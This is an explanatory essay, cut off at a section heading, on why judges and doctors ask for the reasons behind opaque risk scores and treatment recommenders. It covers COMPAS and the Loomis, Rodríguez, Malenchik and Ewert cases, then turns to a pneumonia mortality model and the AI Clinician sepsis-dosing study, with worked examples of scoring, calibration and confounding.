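# Why judges and doctors ask for the reasons behind AI risk scores and treatment recommendations

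## What are these systems, and what makes one opaque?

Courts and hospitals use software that turns facts about a person into advice about them. In criminal justice, the advice is usually a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend within a set period. In medicine, it may come from a treatment recommender, software that suggests a drug, a dose or a course of care for a patient. The judge or doctor often cannot see how the software arrived at its advice. Lawyers, physicians and computer scientists disagree about how much that matters and what would count as an adequate explanation.

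Scoring people by adding up points is much older than modern AI. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces the practice in criminology to 1928, when the Burgess model gave parole candidates points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Physicians have since devised hundreds of point systems. *Using Risk/Needs Assessments in Reentry Services* (Stein, Pranschke and Pasternack, 2023) found that criminal justice agencies in all 50 states and the District of Columbia now use such tools for decisions ranging from pretrial release to sentencing and supervision.

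### What the judge and the doctor receive

A judge usually sees the score in a presentence report, which corrections staff write between conviction and sentencing. The report covers the offence and the person's criminal record, family, work and health. The best-known scoring tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Northpointe, now called equivant, developed in the late 1990s. Staff fill it in using the person's criminal file and an interview. The COMPAS report in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) had a chart with three bars, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale of one to ten. A separate part rated needs such as housing, employment and substance abuse.

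COMPAS is still in use. Staff in Wisconsin completed 29,181 assessments in the year to June 2025, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025), and the same software supports the state's presentence investigations. The company now also offers a revised version, COMPAS-R Core, which equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes* presents as its newest assessment. The scoring described below is from the older version.

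States differ in what they show the judge. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) adds a grid of needs to the report, each rated unlikely, probable or highly probable, with a supervision suggestion beside it. In the manual's sample case, a 19-year-old convicted of carrying a concealed weapon is rated "highly probable" for problems with work and education, and the agent suggests assessing him for a school-equivalency course and a work programme. Two judges in Kalamazoo County tried the format on almost 350 reports in 2015 and 2016. Both said the format had not changed their sentences but had helped them fit the terms of probation to the person.

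The judge makes the decision. In a fact sheet on COMPAS, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections told users that the tool should not be "the sole or deciding factor" in sentencing. Michigan does not use COMPAS results to choose between prison and community supervision.

Doctors have no equivalent of the presentence report. A program for depression might list several antidepressants in order, with a predicted chance of recovery beside each. A dosing program might propose a number of milligrams, and a care pathway might set out a scan, then a drug, then a review after six weeks. The doctor decides what to offer, and the patient decides whether to accept it. Recommending a treatment is also harder than scoring risk, because it requires comparing what would happen to the same patient under different treatments, and the records show only how each past patient did on the treatment they got. Most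 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) help with scans rather than choose drugs. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts more than 1,250 AI devices with FDA marketing authorisation as of early 2025, 76% of them in radiology.

In both settings, a human signs the order. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, weakens this safeguard. A doctor who would have checked a patient's kidney function before choosing a dose may skip the check when a dose is already on the screen.

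### How facts become a score

Most risk scores are additive, and an invented example with three factors is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that a tool gives 1 point to anyone under 25, 2 points to anyone with three or more earlier convictions, and 1 point to anyone who has broken the terms of supervision before. Call the total S. A standard formula, the logistic function, then turns the total into a probability:

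$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S-3)}}$$

The formula converts any total into a probability between 0 and 1, and the 3 in it sets the total that gives a probability of 50%. Finally, somebody chooses the probability at which each label starts, which here is 20% for "medium" and 50% for "high".

| Total points | Estimated chance of reoffending within two years | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Low |
| 1 | 12% | Low |
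| 2 | 27% | Medium |
| 3 | 50% | High |
| 4 | 73% | High |

A 24-year-old man with four convictions and no breach of supervision gets 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 points, a 50% estimate and the label "high". On his 25th birthday, his estimate drops to 27% and his label to "medium". If the designers had set the cutoff for "high" at 60%, he would have been "medium" at 24 too, with the same record and estimate. Designers can use data to set the weights, but where they put the cutoffs is a policy choice.

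Real scores can be nearly this simple. Rudin gives one with five items, based on age and prior arrests, that predicts arrest within three years of release. Its totals run from −1 to 4 and correspond to risks from 11.9% to 95.3%. A program called RiskSLIM chose the items and their points by searching whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the combination that best fitted the data. It applied a penalty for each extra item, so it kept an item only if the improvement in fit outweighed the penalty.

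COMPAS also adds up weighted answers. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes its two main risk scales as linear equations and lists 25 items for general reoffending and 28 for violent reoffending. (Rudin's figure of more than 130 factors seems inconsistent with those counts unless it refers to the full questionnaire, much of which measures needs.) COMPAS differs from the invented score in its last step. It ranks the person's total against a comparison group, called the norm group, and reports which tenth of the group the total falls in, rather than a probability. Tenths 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium, and 8 to 10 high. In the guide's composite group of 7,381 people, a total of 0.1 on the general scale falls in the seventh tenth (medium) and a total of 0.3 in the eighth (high).

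The agency that uses the tool selects the norm group, and roughly 30% of that group will be rated "high" regardless of how many go on to reoffend. According to the guide, if the norm group consisted of very violent people, a low score would not necessarily mean a low risk of violence.

A judge who sees only the label can easily miss all of it. In *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025) cite research in which mock jurors who heard "high risk" greatly overestimated the probability it stood for. They want tools to state how likely an outcome is and what that outcome is, since many scores group misdemeanour arrests with felonies.

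### Two ways of being accurate

Claims about accuracy in this field mostly rest on two measures, and a tool can do well on one and badly on the other.

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who had the outcome than to a random person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gave scores of 70% and 40% to Ann and Bob, who reoffended, and 50% and 20% to Carl and Dina, who did not. There are four ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender. The model ranks three of these pairs correctly but scores Bob below Carl, so its AUC is 0.75.

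Calibration is the match between predicted and observed rates. If a model gives 100 people a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should have the outcome. Halving the four predictions above, to 35%, 20%, 25% and 10%, leaves their order and the AUC of 0.75 unchanged. But the predictions now add up to about one reoffender instead of about two, and two people in the group reoffended. Conversely, a model that gives everybody 50% matches the overall rate in this group exactly but cannot distinguish those who reoffended from those who did not.

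The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* reports AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74 from studies dated 2008 to 2011, most of them by the company that developed COMPAS, and calls the results generally moderate to strong. At an AUC of 0.70, the tool wrongly orders three in ten pairs of one person who reoffended and one who didn't. Calibration is harder to check because a rank of 8 comes with no predicted probability to compare with the actual rate of reoffending. Someone first has to work out how often people with an 8 reoffend in the judge's jurisdiction.

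### Secrecy, complexity and lack of training

An opaque model is one whose reasoning its user cannot see. Rudin, who uses the older term "black box", separates models that are too complicated for any human to understand from models that a company keeps secret. COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret. Northpointe published the general form of the equations and the cut-off points but treats the model itself as a trade secret. Based on the documentation, Rudin thinks anyone could follow the model if the company released it. Rost agrees that forcing companies to disclose their models could remove this kind of opacity.

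Publishing a deep neural network would do little to make it understandable. Such a model passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, using weights that are set by training and can number in the millions. No single weight means anything on its own, and doctors who read all of them still wouldn't know how the model reached its result. But outsiders know what goes into a published network and can run it on test cases, whereas the owner of a secret model may not let them query it at all. Secrecy can also encourage complexity, since a short secret formula is easy to reconstruct from its outputs, and Rudin points out that this gives the owner a reason to make it more complicated.

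A tool can also be opaque because nobody taught its users how it works, and neither publishing the tool nor simplifying its model fixes that. The violent reoffending scale in COMPAS leaves out the offence for which the person is being sentenced. Michigan's manual states this, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know it, and those judges may assume that the score already reflects a brutal crime. In *Loomis*, an expert witness testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing the defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Northpointe's guide had contained part of the answer since 2012, because it describes a sample from prisons, jails, parole and probation sites across the country, but only the agency could have said which norm group it had picked. Moore and colleagues therefore ask for teaching material for judges and lawyers as well as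 disclosure.

### What counts as an explanation

People who ask for "the reasons" behind a score may want different things. An explanation of the whole model shows how it treats everybody. For the invented score, that is the list of points, the formula and the cutoffs. An explanation of one output covers a single person, for example that this man has 3 points, 2 for his convictions and 1 for his age. It can also be a counterfactual, the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as "at 25 he would have been rated medium risk". Counterfactuals are more useful to a refused borrower, who can pay off a debt and apply again, than to a defendant, who can't change his age or his record.

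The explanation of one decision can be shorter than the full model. Rudin gives the example of a lender whose model contains hundreds of separate grounds for refusal. The full list might run to pages, but any one ground is enough to refuse a loan, so a refused applicant needs to see only the ground that applied to her.

Disclosure of how a model was built and tested is a separate matter. It covers where the data came from, why the designers chose these factors and weights, and how accurate the tool proved and on whom. Moore and colleagues would require it for any system used in criminal justice, along with independent testing and a description of the logic that the people affected can understand. They consider publishing the source code generally neither necessary nor sufficient. Disclosure can also come without an explanation of individual results. According to Rost, FDA reviewers can still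 assess the performance of most authorised devices, and a doctor might reasonably trust a well-tested device without knowing why it flagged a particular scan.

There are two ways to explain a model's output. The first is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it turns the inputs into the output. What counts as interpretable depends on the field. For records in rows and columns, it often means a model with a handful of factors, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. For photographs, Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing its head or throat with stored examples. The second way is to keep the opaque model and use another method, such as the widely used LIME or SHAP, to produce an after-the-fact explanation. An interpretable model's calculation is itself the explanation. An after-the-fact explanation is called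 faithful if it matches what the model computed, but it may not match, because the second method can reproduce the model's outputs while relying on different factors.

How much of this a person needs depends on their role. A judge or doctor has to combine the advice with facts the software never had, so it is most useful for them to know what the model took into account and what it left out. The defendant or patient is often the person best placed to notice a wrong input. If staff mistype one answer in a hundred, a 25-item scale will contain at least one error in about 22% of cases, and a defendant who sees only the final score cannot find it. An auditor does not need an explanation of any single case, but does need the model, or at least the right to run it, and the outcomes of many people in the place where it is used. California requires such audits of its pretrial tools every three years.

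## Why would a judge need the reasons behind a risk score?

The leading American decision on secret risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin issued in July 2016. Prosecutors in La Crosse County charged Eric Loomis with five offences because they believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

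The presentence report rated Loomis high risk on all three COMPAS scales, but it included a warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including on supervision, and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five on supervision. The maximum was 17 and a half years in all.

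### The three arguments and the court's answers

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

Loomis first argued that he could not check the accuracy of his score because Northpointe kept the formula secret. A Wisconsin judge must base a sentence on accurate information, and defendants may read the presentence report to check it. Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court found a death sentence unconstitutional because the judge had used information that the defence never saw.

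The Wisconsin court thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the COMPAS report. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could dispute any of these answers, or use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. The court also cited a New York study that had found the tool's accuracy satisfactory. Research in California had mixed results. A 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not yet completed its own study.

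Loomis also argued that a score built from group data had deprived him of an individualized sentence. The court accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person. A sentence decided by the score might therefore be unlawful, but a judge who weighed the score alongside other factors would have more information.

Loomis's third objection was that COMPAS takes gender into account. The court replied that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both. The court also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender. He had not invoked the separate constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so the court did not decide whether COMPAS violated it.

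Judges could go on using COMPAS, but within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether a person would be safe under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to state the limits on using the scores, along with five warnings:

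- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and cannot single out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately class minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
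- The developer built COMPAS for corrections staff to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

The judge who sentenced Loomis had named the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation, which is hard to reconcile with these rules. The court upheld the sentence anyway. The judge had said at a later hearing that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged that sentence if the judge had never mentioned the scores.

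Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. The justices requested the views of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, but declined to hear the case, as the law blog Written Description (2017) reported. Their refusal, in June 2017, left the constitutional question undecided.

### Can a defendant check a score by checking his answers?

The dispute over gender in Loomis's case suggests that a defendant who can check his answers may still be unable to check his score. The court's response on accuracy assumes that, for practical purposes, he can. Loomis could see that he was correctly recorded as male, but nobody in the courtroom could say how that affected his score. He believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment and then ranked each person against others of the same sex.

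Those two methods would push his score in opposite directions. Adding points for being male would raise it, while ranking him only against other men would give him a lower score than ranking him against everybody, if men have higher totals than women on average. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had got few answers.

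The list of questions may not have been complete either. Its 21 questions covered fixed facts such as criminal history, but the court noted that the scores also drew on matters such as drug use and criminal associates.

Even a complete list of factors can leave out how much each one counted, as the invented three-factor score shows. The 24-year-old with four convictions was rated "high" with 3 points, 2 for having at least three convictions and 1 for being under 25. A second tool might give 3 points for being under 25 and none for convictions. He would see the same answers and the same label from both tools. If he discovered that two of the four convictions belonged to another man with the same name, correcting the record would lower him to 1 point, a 12% risk and the label "low" on the first tool, but would not change his result on the second.

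Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) make a similar criticism of *Loomis* in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. They argue that one person's answers and score cannot show whether the result came from something about him, from the group he belongs to, or from a mismatch between the tool's reference population and the place where a court is using it. General validation studies cannot settle that question for him either.

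Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, had to find out for himself whether a wrong answer on his risk assessment mattered, as the lawyer Rebecca Wexler recounts in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). He went to prison at 16 for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, but the parole board turned him down in July 2016, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. The official who filled in his assessment had ticked "yes" for question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues".

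Rodríguez could see that the answer was wrong but not how it had affected his score, so he compared his form with those of other prisoners. He found a man whose answers matched his own except on question 19. Then staff reassessed another man and changed his "yes" on that question to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1 on the ten-point scale. Rodríguez's score might not have fallen as far, because it also depended on his other answers, but he now had good evidence that the question mattered. He also noticed that some men who had been violent within the past two years had a "no" and a low score. The answer to question 19 is the official's opinion, which is harder to correct from a file than a date or a conviction.

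Even then, he could not get the mistake fixed. An official agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody redid the assessment. In January 2017 he went back to the board with the same score, and the commissioners released him. His release makes it harder to say how much the score had counted in the first refusal, although the board had named it as a significant concern. If the formula had been published, he would not have had to investigate the score himself, but he would still have needed someone with a duty to correct the form. The secrecy continued after his case, and in 2023 the law professor Martha Rayner criticised the lack of transparency around New York's parole version of COMPAS, according to Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023).

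### Having to prove the need for proof

Rodríguez had other prisoners to compare himself with. A defendant without that advantage can ask a court to order the company to disclose its formula, but he usually has to show first why he needs it, which is hard to do without having seen the formula. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof". They looked at 24 proceedings with disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program for interpreting DNA samples, and found that the courts had declined to order disclosure in 21.

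In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered a company to give the defence access to the code of its DNA program. The defence's argument depended on an earlier court order that had disclosed the code of a rival company's program, which used a similar method. An audit of the rival's code had found that the program left out some of the data, which overstated the likelihood of guilt, and that its documentation didn't reveal the omission.

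Risk scores face less scrutiny than DNA evidence. At trial, a judge can exclude scientific evidence that fails a reliability test, but in Wisconsin and Indiana the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. The defendant still has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but he faces the problem of proving that the information is inaccurate.

Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that courts should not recognise any trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. In Washington Monthly, she proposes that they instead use protective orders, as they already do in commercial disputes. These orders let the other side examine the material and punish anyone who misuses it. TrueAllele's main competitor, STRmix, offered its code to defence teams on those terms and claimed 54% of the US market. Its developer said the business depended more on training and support than on the code.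 A company that sells little besides its formula might have more to lose, but Wexler would still not let it withhold the formula from the defence.

### Counting the same fact twice

A judge can also go wrong with a score that contains no mistakes. The judge who sentenced Loomis gave Loomis's history on supervision and his risk assessment as separate reasons. But the assessment, COMPAS, included questions about returns to custody while on parole and new arrests while on probation. Loomis's failures on supervision may therefore have counted against him twice, once directly and once through the score.

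The invented score shows how large the effect could be. Take a 30-year-old man with four earlier convictions and a past breach of supervision. He gets 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 points, which is a 50% risk. A person with none of the three factors gets 0 points and a 5% risk. It helps here to think in odds, the chance that someone reoffends divided by the chance that he doesn't. The score's formula then becomes

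$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{S-3}$$

and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Three points multiply them by about 20.

Suppose the judge reads the man's file before looking at the score and correctly estimates his risk at 50%. If she then treats the label "high" as new evidence of the same strength, she in effect multiplies the odds by 20 again.

| What the estimate includes | Odds of reoffending | Risk |
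|---|---|---|
| None of the three factors | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| His record, counted once | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| His record, counted again through the score | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Judges don't do this arithmetic, and few would give a label that much weight. But any increase above 50% would be a mistake, because all 3 points came from facts the judge had already considered. She could see that from the breakdown, and also that a 24-year-old with the same convictions and no breach has the same total because he gets one point for his age instead of one for a breach.

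The score could still be useful to the judge. If she had guessed from the file that the risk of reoffending was 80%, a score of 50% would be a good reason to lower her estimate to match. But she should use the score to correct her estimate rather than add to it. She may also have a legitimate reason to consider the record twice, if she thinks repeat offending makes a person more blameworthy as well as more likely to reoffend.

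The Indiana Supreme Court had already dealt with this objection in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), a case about two other assessment tools. The justices said that sentencing evidence often repeats itself and that they trusted trial judges to give the scores appropriate weight. Any judge will recognise a conviction that appears on two pages of a report as one conviction, but it is harder for her to allow for the repetition when the conviction has gone into a total whose parts she cannot see.

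### When a fact raises risk but lowers blame

Some facts make a person more likely to reoffend but also less deserving of punishment. Youth is the clearest example. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) examines this problem. Wisconsin's corrections department told its staff that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failure on supervision would score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence. Yet judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less mature and have more time to change. At Rodríguez's second hearing, a commissioner noted that he was 16 at the time of the crime and could still rebuild his life.

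On the invented score, the point for age moves the 24-year-old with four convictions from "medium" to "high". A judge who means to be lenient because he is young may see the label and give him a longer sentence, without realising that she is punishing him for his age. If she knew, she could treat his youth as lowering his blame when she decides how much punishment he deserves, and as a reason for closer supervision after release. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin wanted judges to keep those questions apart, and quoted scholars who warned against using risk to give offenders "more time than they morally deserve". A judge would struggle to follow that advice if she saw only a bar on a chart and not the factors behind it.

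The same difficulty arises in parole decisions. In a brief to the highest court in Massachusetts, the privacy organisation EPIC (2022) argued that the parole board's risk tool was opaque and inappropriate for juvenile offenders. The case involved Jose Rodriguez, who was serving a life sentence for a crime he had committed as a juvenile.

### Giving reasons that a higher court can review

Judges must explain their sentences so that a higher court can review them. In Wisconsin, an appeal court can set aside a sentence that lacks "an explained judicial reasoning process". If a judge calls a man dangerous because he has attacked three people, the appeal court can examine the evidence for the attacks. The court has nothing further to examine if her reason is that COMPAS rated him high risk.

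Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. The majority required only that judges cite other factors that support the sentence on their own. That rule guards against a sentence based on the score alone, but it gives judges little reason to find out how the score works, because listing enough other grounds protects them against reversal.

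*The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deeks, 2019) argues that judges should demand explanations and have reasons of their own to do so. They have to justify their sentences, they worry about reversal, and they want to protect due process and the standing of the courts. Deeks would let judges work out, case by case, what sort of explanation a sentencing court, a jury or a defendant needs, and developers would then build it. She accepts that explanations can be expensive, expose trade secrets and reduce accuracy, although computer scientists disagree about the loss of accuracy.

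*Loomis* is an awkward precedent for this proposal. The justices were deciding a case about a secret tool and could not get a clear account of it from either side. Northpointe then offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, and the court refused it without comment. Abrahamson, who dissented from the refusal, wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get".

### How much protection comes from treating a score as advice?

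Courts that accept opaque scores usually reply that the score is only one piece of advice among many. *Malenchik* is the fullest statement of that position. Anthony Malenchik had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The trial judge mentioned his high scores on the LSI-R, which assesses the risk of reoffending, and the SASSI, which assesses substance dependence, and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended. The Indiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence because the judge had ample other grounds, such as Malenchik's record and the fact that he was on probation at the time.

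The Indiana justices held that a score cannot be an aggravating or mitigating circumstance and cannot determine the length of a sentence. It can help a judge decide whether to suspend part of the sentence, what conditions to put on probation and which treatment to order. The judge can also ignore it, and in a companion case summarised in Case Clips (2010), the court found no error when a trial judge disregarded the defendant's LSI-R score.

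Malenchik had complained that defence lawyers did not receive the scoring sheets before the hearing. The court answered that defendants see the results in the presentence report and can bring contrary evidence or challenge how staff did the assessment. But the LSI-R requires staff to judge things like attitudes and family life, often by choosing between phrases like "some room for improvement" and "need for improvement". A defendant who has not seen the sheet will struggle to dispute a particular rating.

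It is also hard to establish afterwards how much weight a judge gave the score. The transcript in *Malenchik* was so badly punctuated that the justices could not tell whether the trial judge had called the risk of reoffending "quite high" because of the scores. In *Loomis*, the main evidence that COMPAS had made no difference was the judge's own statement, made after Loomis had challenged the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, though an appeal court can rarely tell which a judge has done.

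In some places, officials can't simply disregard a risk score. ProPublica reported that a new Louisiana law had given much of the parole board's power to an algorithm called TIGER, which prevents thousands of prisoners from getting early release and does not consider their efforts at rehabilitation.

A better defence of risk scores is that human judgment is often obscure too. Heller, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, studied transcripts of parole interviews in New York. In 40% of the sample, the board had refused parole at least partly because of ill-defined concerns about public safety. Commissioners sometimes refused people with low COMPAS scores, which were probably the most definite evidence in those prisoners' favour. The Wisconsin court also worried about judges falling back on intuition, and the Indiana court cited research in which assessment tools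 predicted reoffending better than officers did. This is a fair argument for giving judges a score, but it does little to justify keeping the formula secret, because a score with a published formula would be just as useful a check on intuition.

### What an explanation would not have settled

The main issue in Canada's leading case, the Supreme Court's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), was whether anyone had shown that the prison service's assessment tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences and had spent more than 30 years in federal custody. The prison service used five tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

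A Canadian statute requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. Seven of the nine justices held that this duty covered the tools' results as well as recorded facts, and that the service had broken it. The service had long known about the concern and could have done the research, yet it kept using the tools. The two dissenters thought the duty covered only recorded facts, such as a prisoner's age and criminal record. Their reading is close to the Wisconsin court's view that Loomis was protected because he could verify his answers.

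Ewert needed a study that compared the tools' predictions with what Indigenous prisoners went on to do. Publishing every formula would not have answered his complaint. Rodríguez's problem was that an official had ticked the wrong box on his form, which even an excellent validation study would not have revealed.

Wisconsin had not validated COMPAS on its own population either, but its court required only a warning, which left each judge to guess how far to discount the score. The outcomes differed partly because Loomis relied on the Constitution, whereas Ewert won under a statute and lost his constitutional claims. Ewert had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, and the prison service had failed to do the research that might have provided it. He won only a declaration that the service had broken the law. According to a case summary by Supreme Court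 of Canada staff, he would still have to apply for judicial review to challenge any decision made about him.

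## Why would a doctor need the reasons behind a treatment recommendation?

A medical model can pass the kind of validation study that Ewert needed and still be dangerous to follow. The best-known example is a pneumonia project from the mid-1990s, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes and revisits with a newer model.

The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors much as a risk score does. Another program was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

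The rule matched the patient records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than the average pneumonia patient. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the care that kept their death rate low.

The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error in several ways, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about errors nobody had found. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

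Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer interpretable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up separate contributions from each factor and from a few pairs of factors, and displays each contribution as a graph. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and an expert could set it to zero or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients got care earlier. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana said that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-writing program had not produced a rule about chest pain.

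Reading the graphs only helps if someone notices when one is wrong. Any doctor would question the asthma graph, but a subtler error might look reasonable. The right number also can't be estimated from the records, since they contain few asthmatic patients who received ordinary care. Whether the graph needs correcting depends on how the model is used. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the uncorrected model is good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under existing care. It needs to be corrected before doctors use it to choose treatment.

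### Estimating what would have happened

The pneumonia model only had to predict deaths, but a treatment recommender has to estimate how patients would have done on a treatment they did not get. It bases this estimate on patients who did get that treatment, which works only if the two groups were otherwise alike. They often are not, because doctors choose treatments based on each patient's condition.

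Suppose a hospital has given drug A to 1,000 patients and drug B to another 1,000. Drug A is better, and doctors have mostly reserved it for the severely ill.

| | Deaths on drug A | Deaths on drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 10 of 200 (5%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| All patients | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 144 of 1,000 (14.4%) |

Drug A has the lower death rate among the severely ill and among the mildly ill, yet its overall death rate is much higher. This is confounding, a misleading association caused by a third factor, here the severity of the illness, that affects both the choice of drug and the chance of dying. To correct it, the software can estimate what would have happened if all 2,000 patients had received the same drug. Half of them were severely ill, so the expected death rates are:

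$$\text{Drug A: } 0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 17.5\%$$

$$\text{Drug B: } 0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 8\% = 24\%$$

The correction needs a record of how ill each patient was. If the doctors judged this at the bedside and never wrote it down, the software has only the bottom row of the table and will recommend the worse drug. Adding data from a million similar patients would not help. Checking the predictions would not help either, because they match the actual death rates of 25% for patients on drug A and 14.4% for those on drug B.

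Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that statistics alone can't establish that the records include every confounding factor. They recommend asking clinicians whether anything important is missing. A doctor who knows that her colleagues save drug A for the patients who look worst could answer that question, but only if she can see which factors the software took into account. A randomised trial deals with the problem by letting chance decide who gets which drug, so the groups should be alike even in ways that nobody recorded.

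### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The most debated treatment recommender is the AI Clinician, a research program for treating sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to find the best doses with reinforcement learning, a method for choosing the series of actions with the highest total reward.

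The researchers started with records of 17,083 intensive care stays at a Boston teaching hospital and used most of them for training. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and summarised the patient's condition in each block with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar conditions, called states. The researchers defined 25 possible treatments by combining five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor.

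Next, they counted how often patients in each state who received each combination moved to each of the other states, died or left hospital. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The program could then calculate the value Q of giving treatment a in state s:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s') + 0.99\,V(s')\bigr]$$

P is the share of patients who moved from s to the next state s′ after treatment a, R is any reward received there, and V is the value of continuing from s′ with the best treatments. The factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The program repeats the calculation until its choice of treatment for each state stops changing.

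Suppose that in one state, just before the end of treatment, 80% of patients on a low dose survived, compared with 70% of those on a high dose. If survival counts as 100 and death as −100, the low dose has a value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 and the high dose has a value of 40, so the program recommends the low dose. But if the doctors gave the high dose to patients who were sicker in ways that the 48 variables missed, the program has made the same mistake as the software that preferred drug B.

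### Grading the doses without a trial

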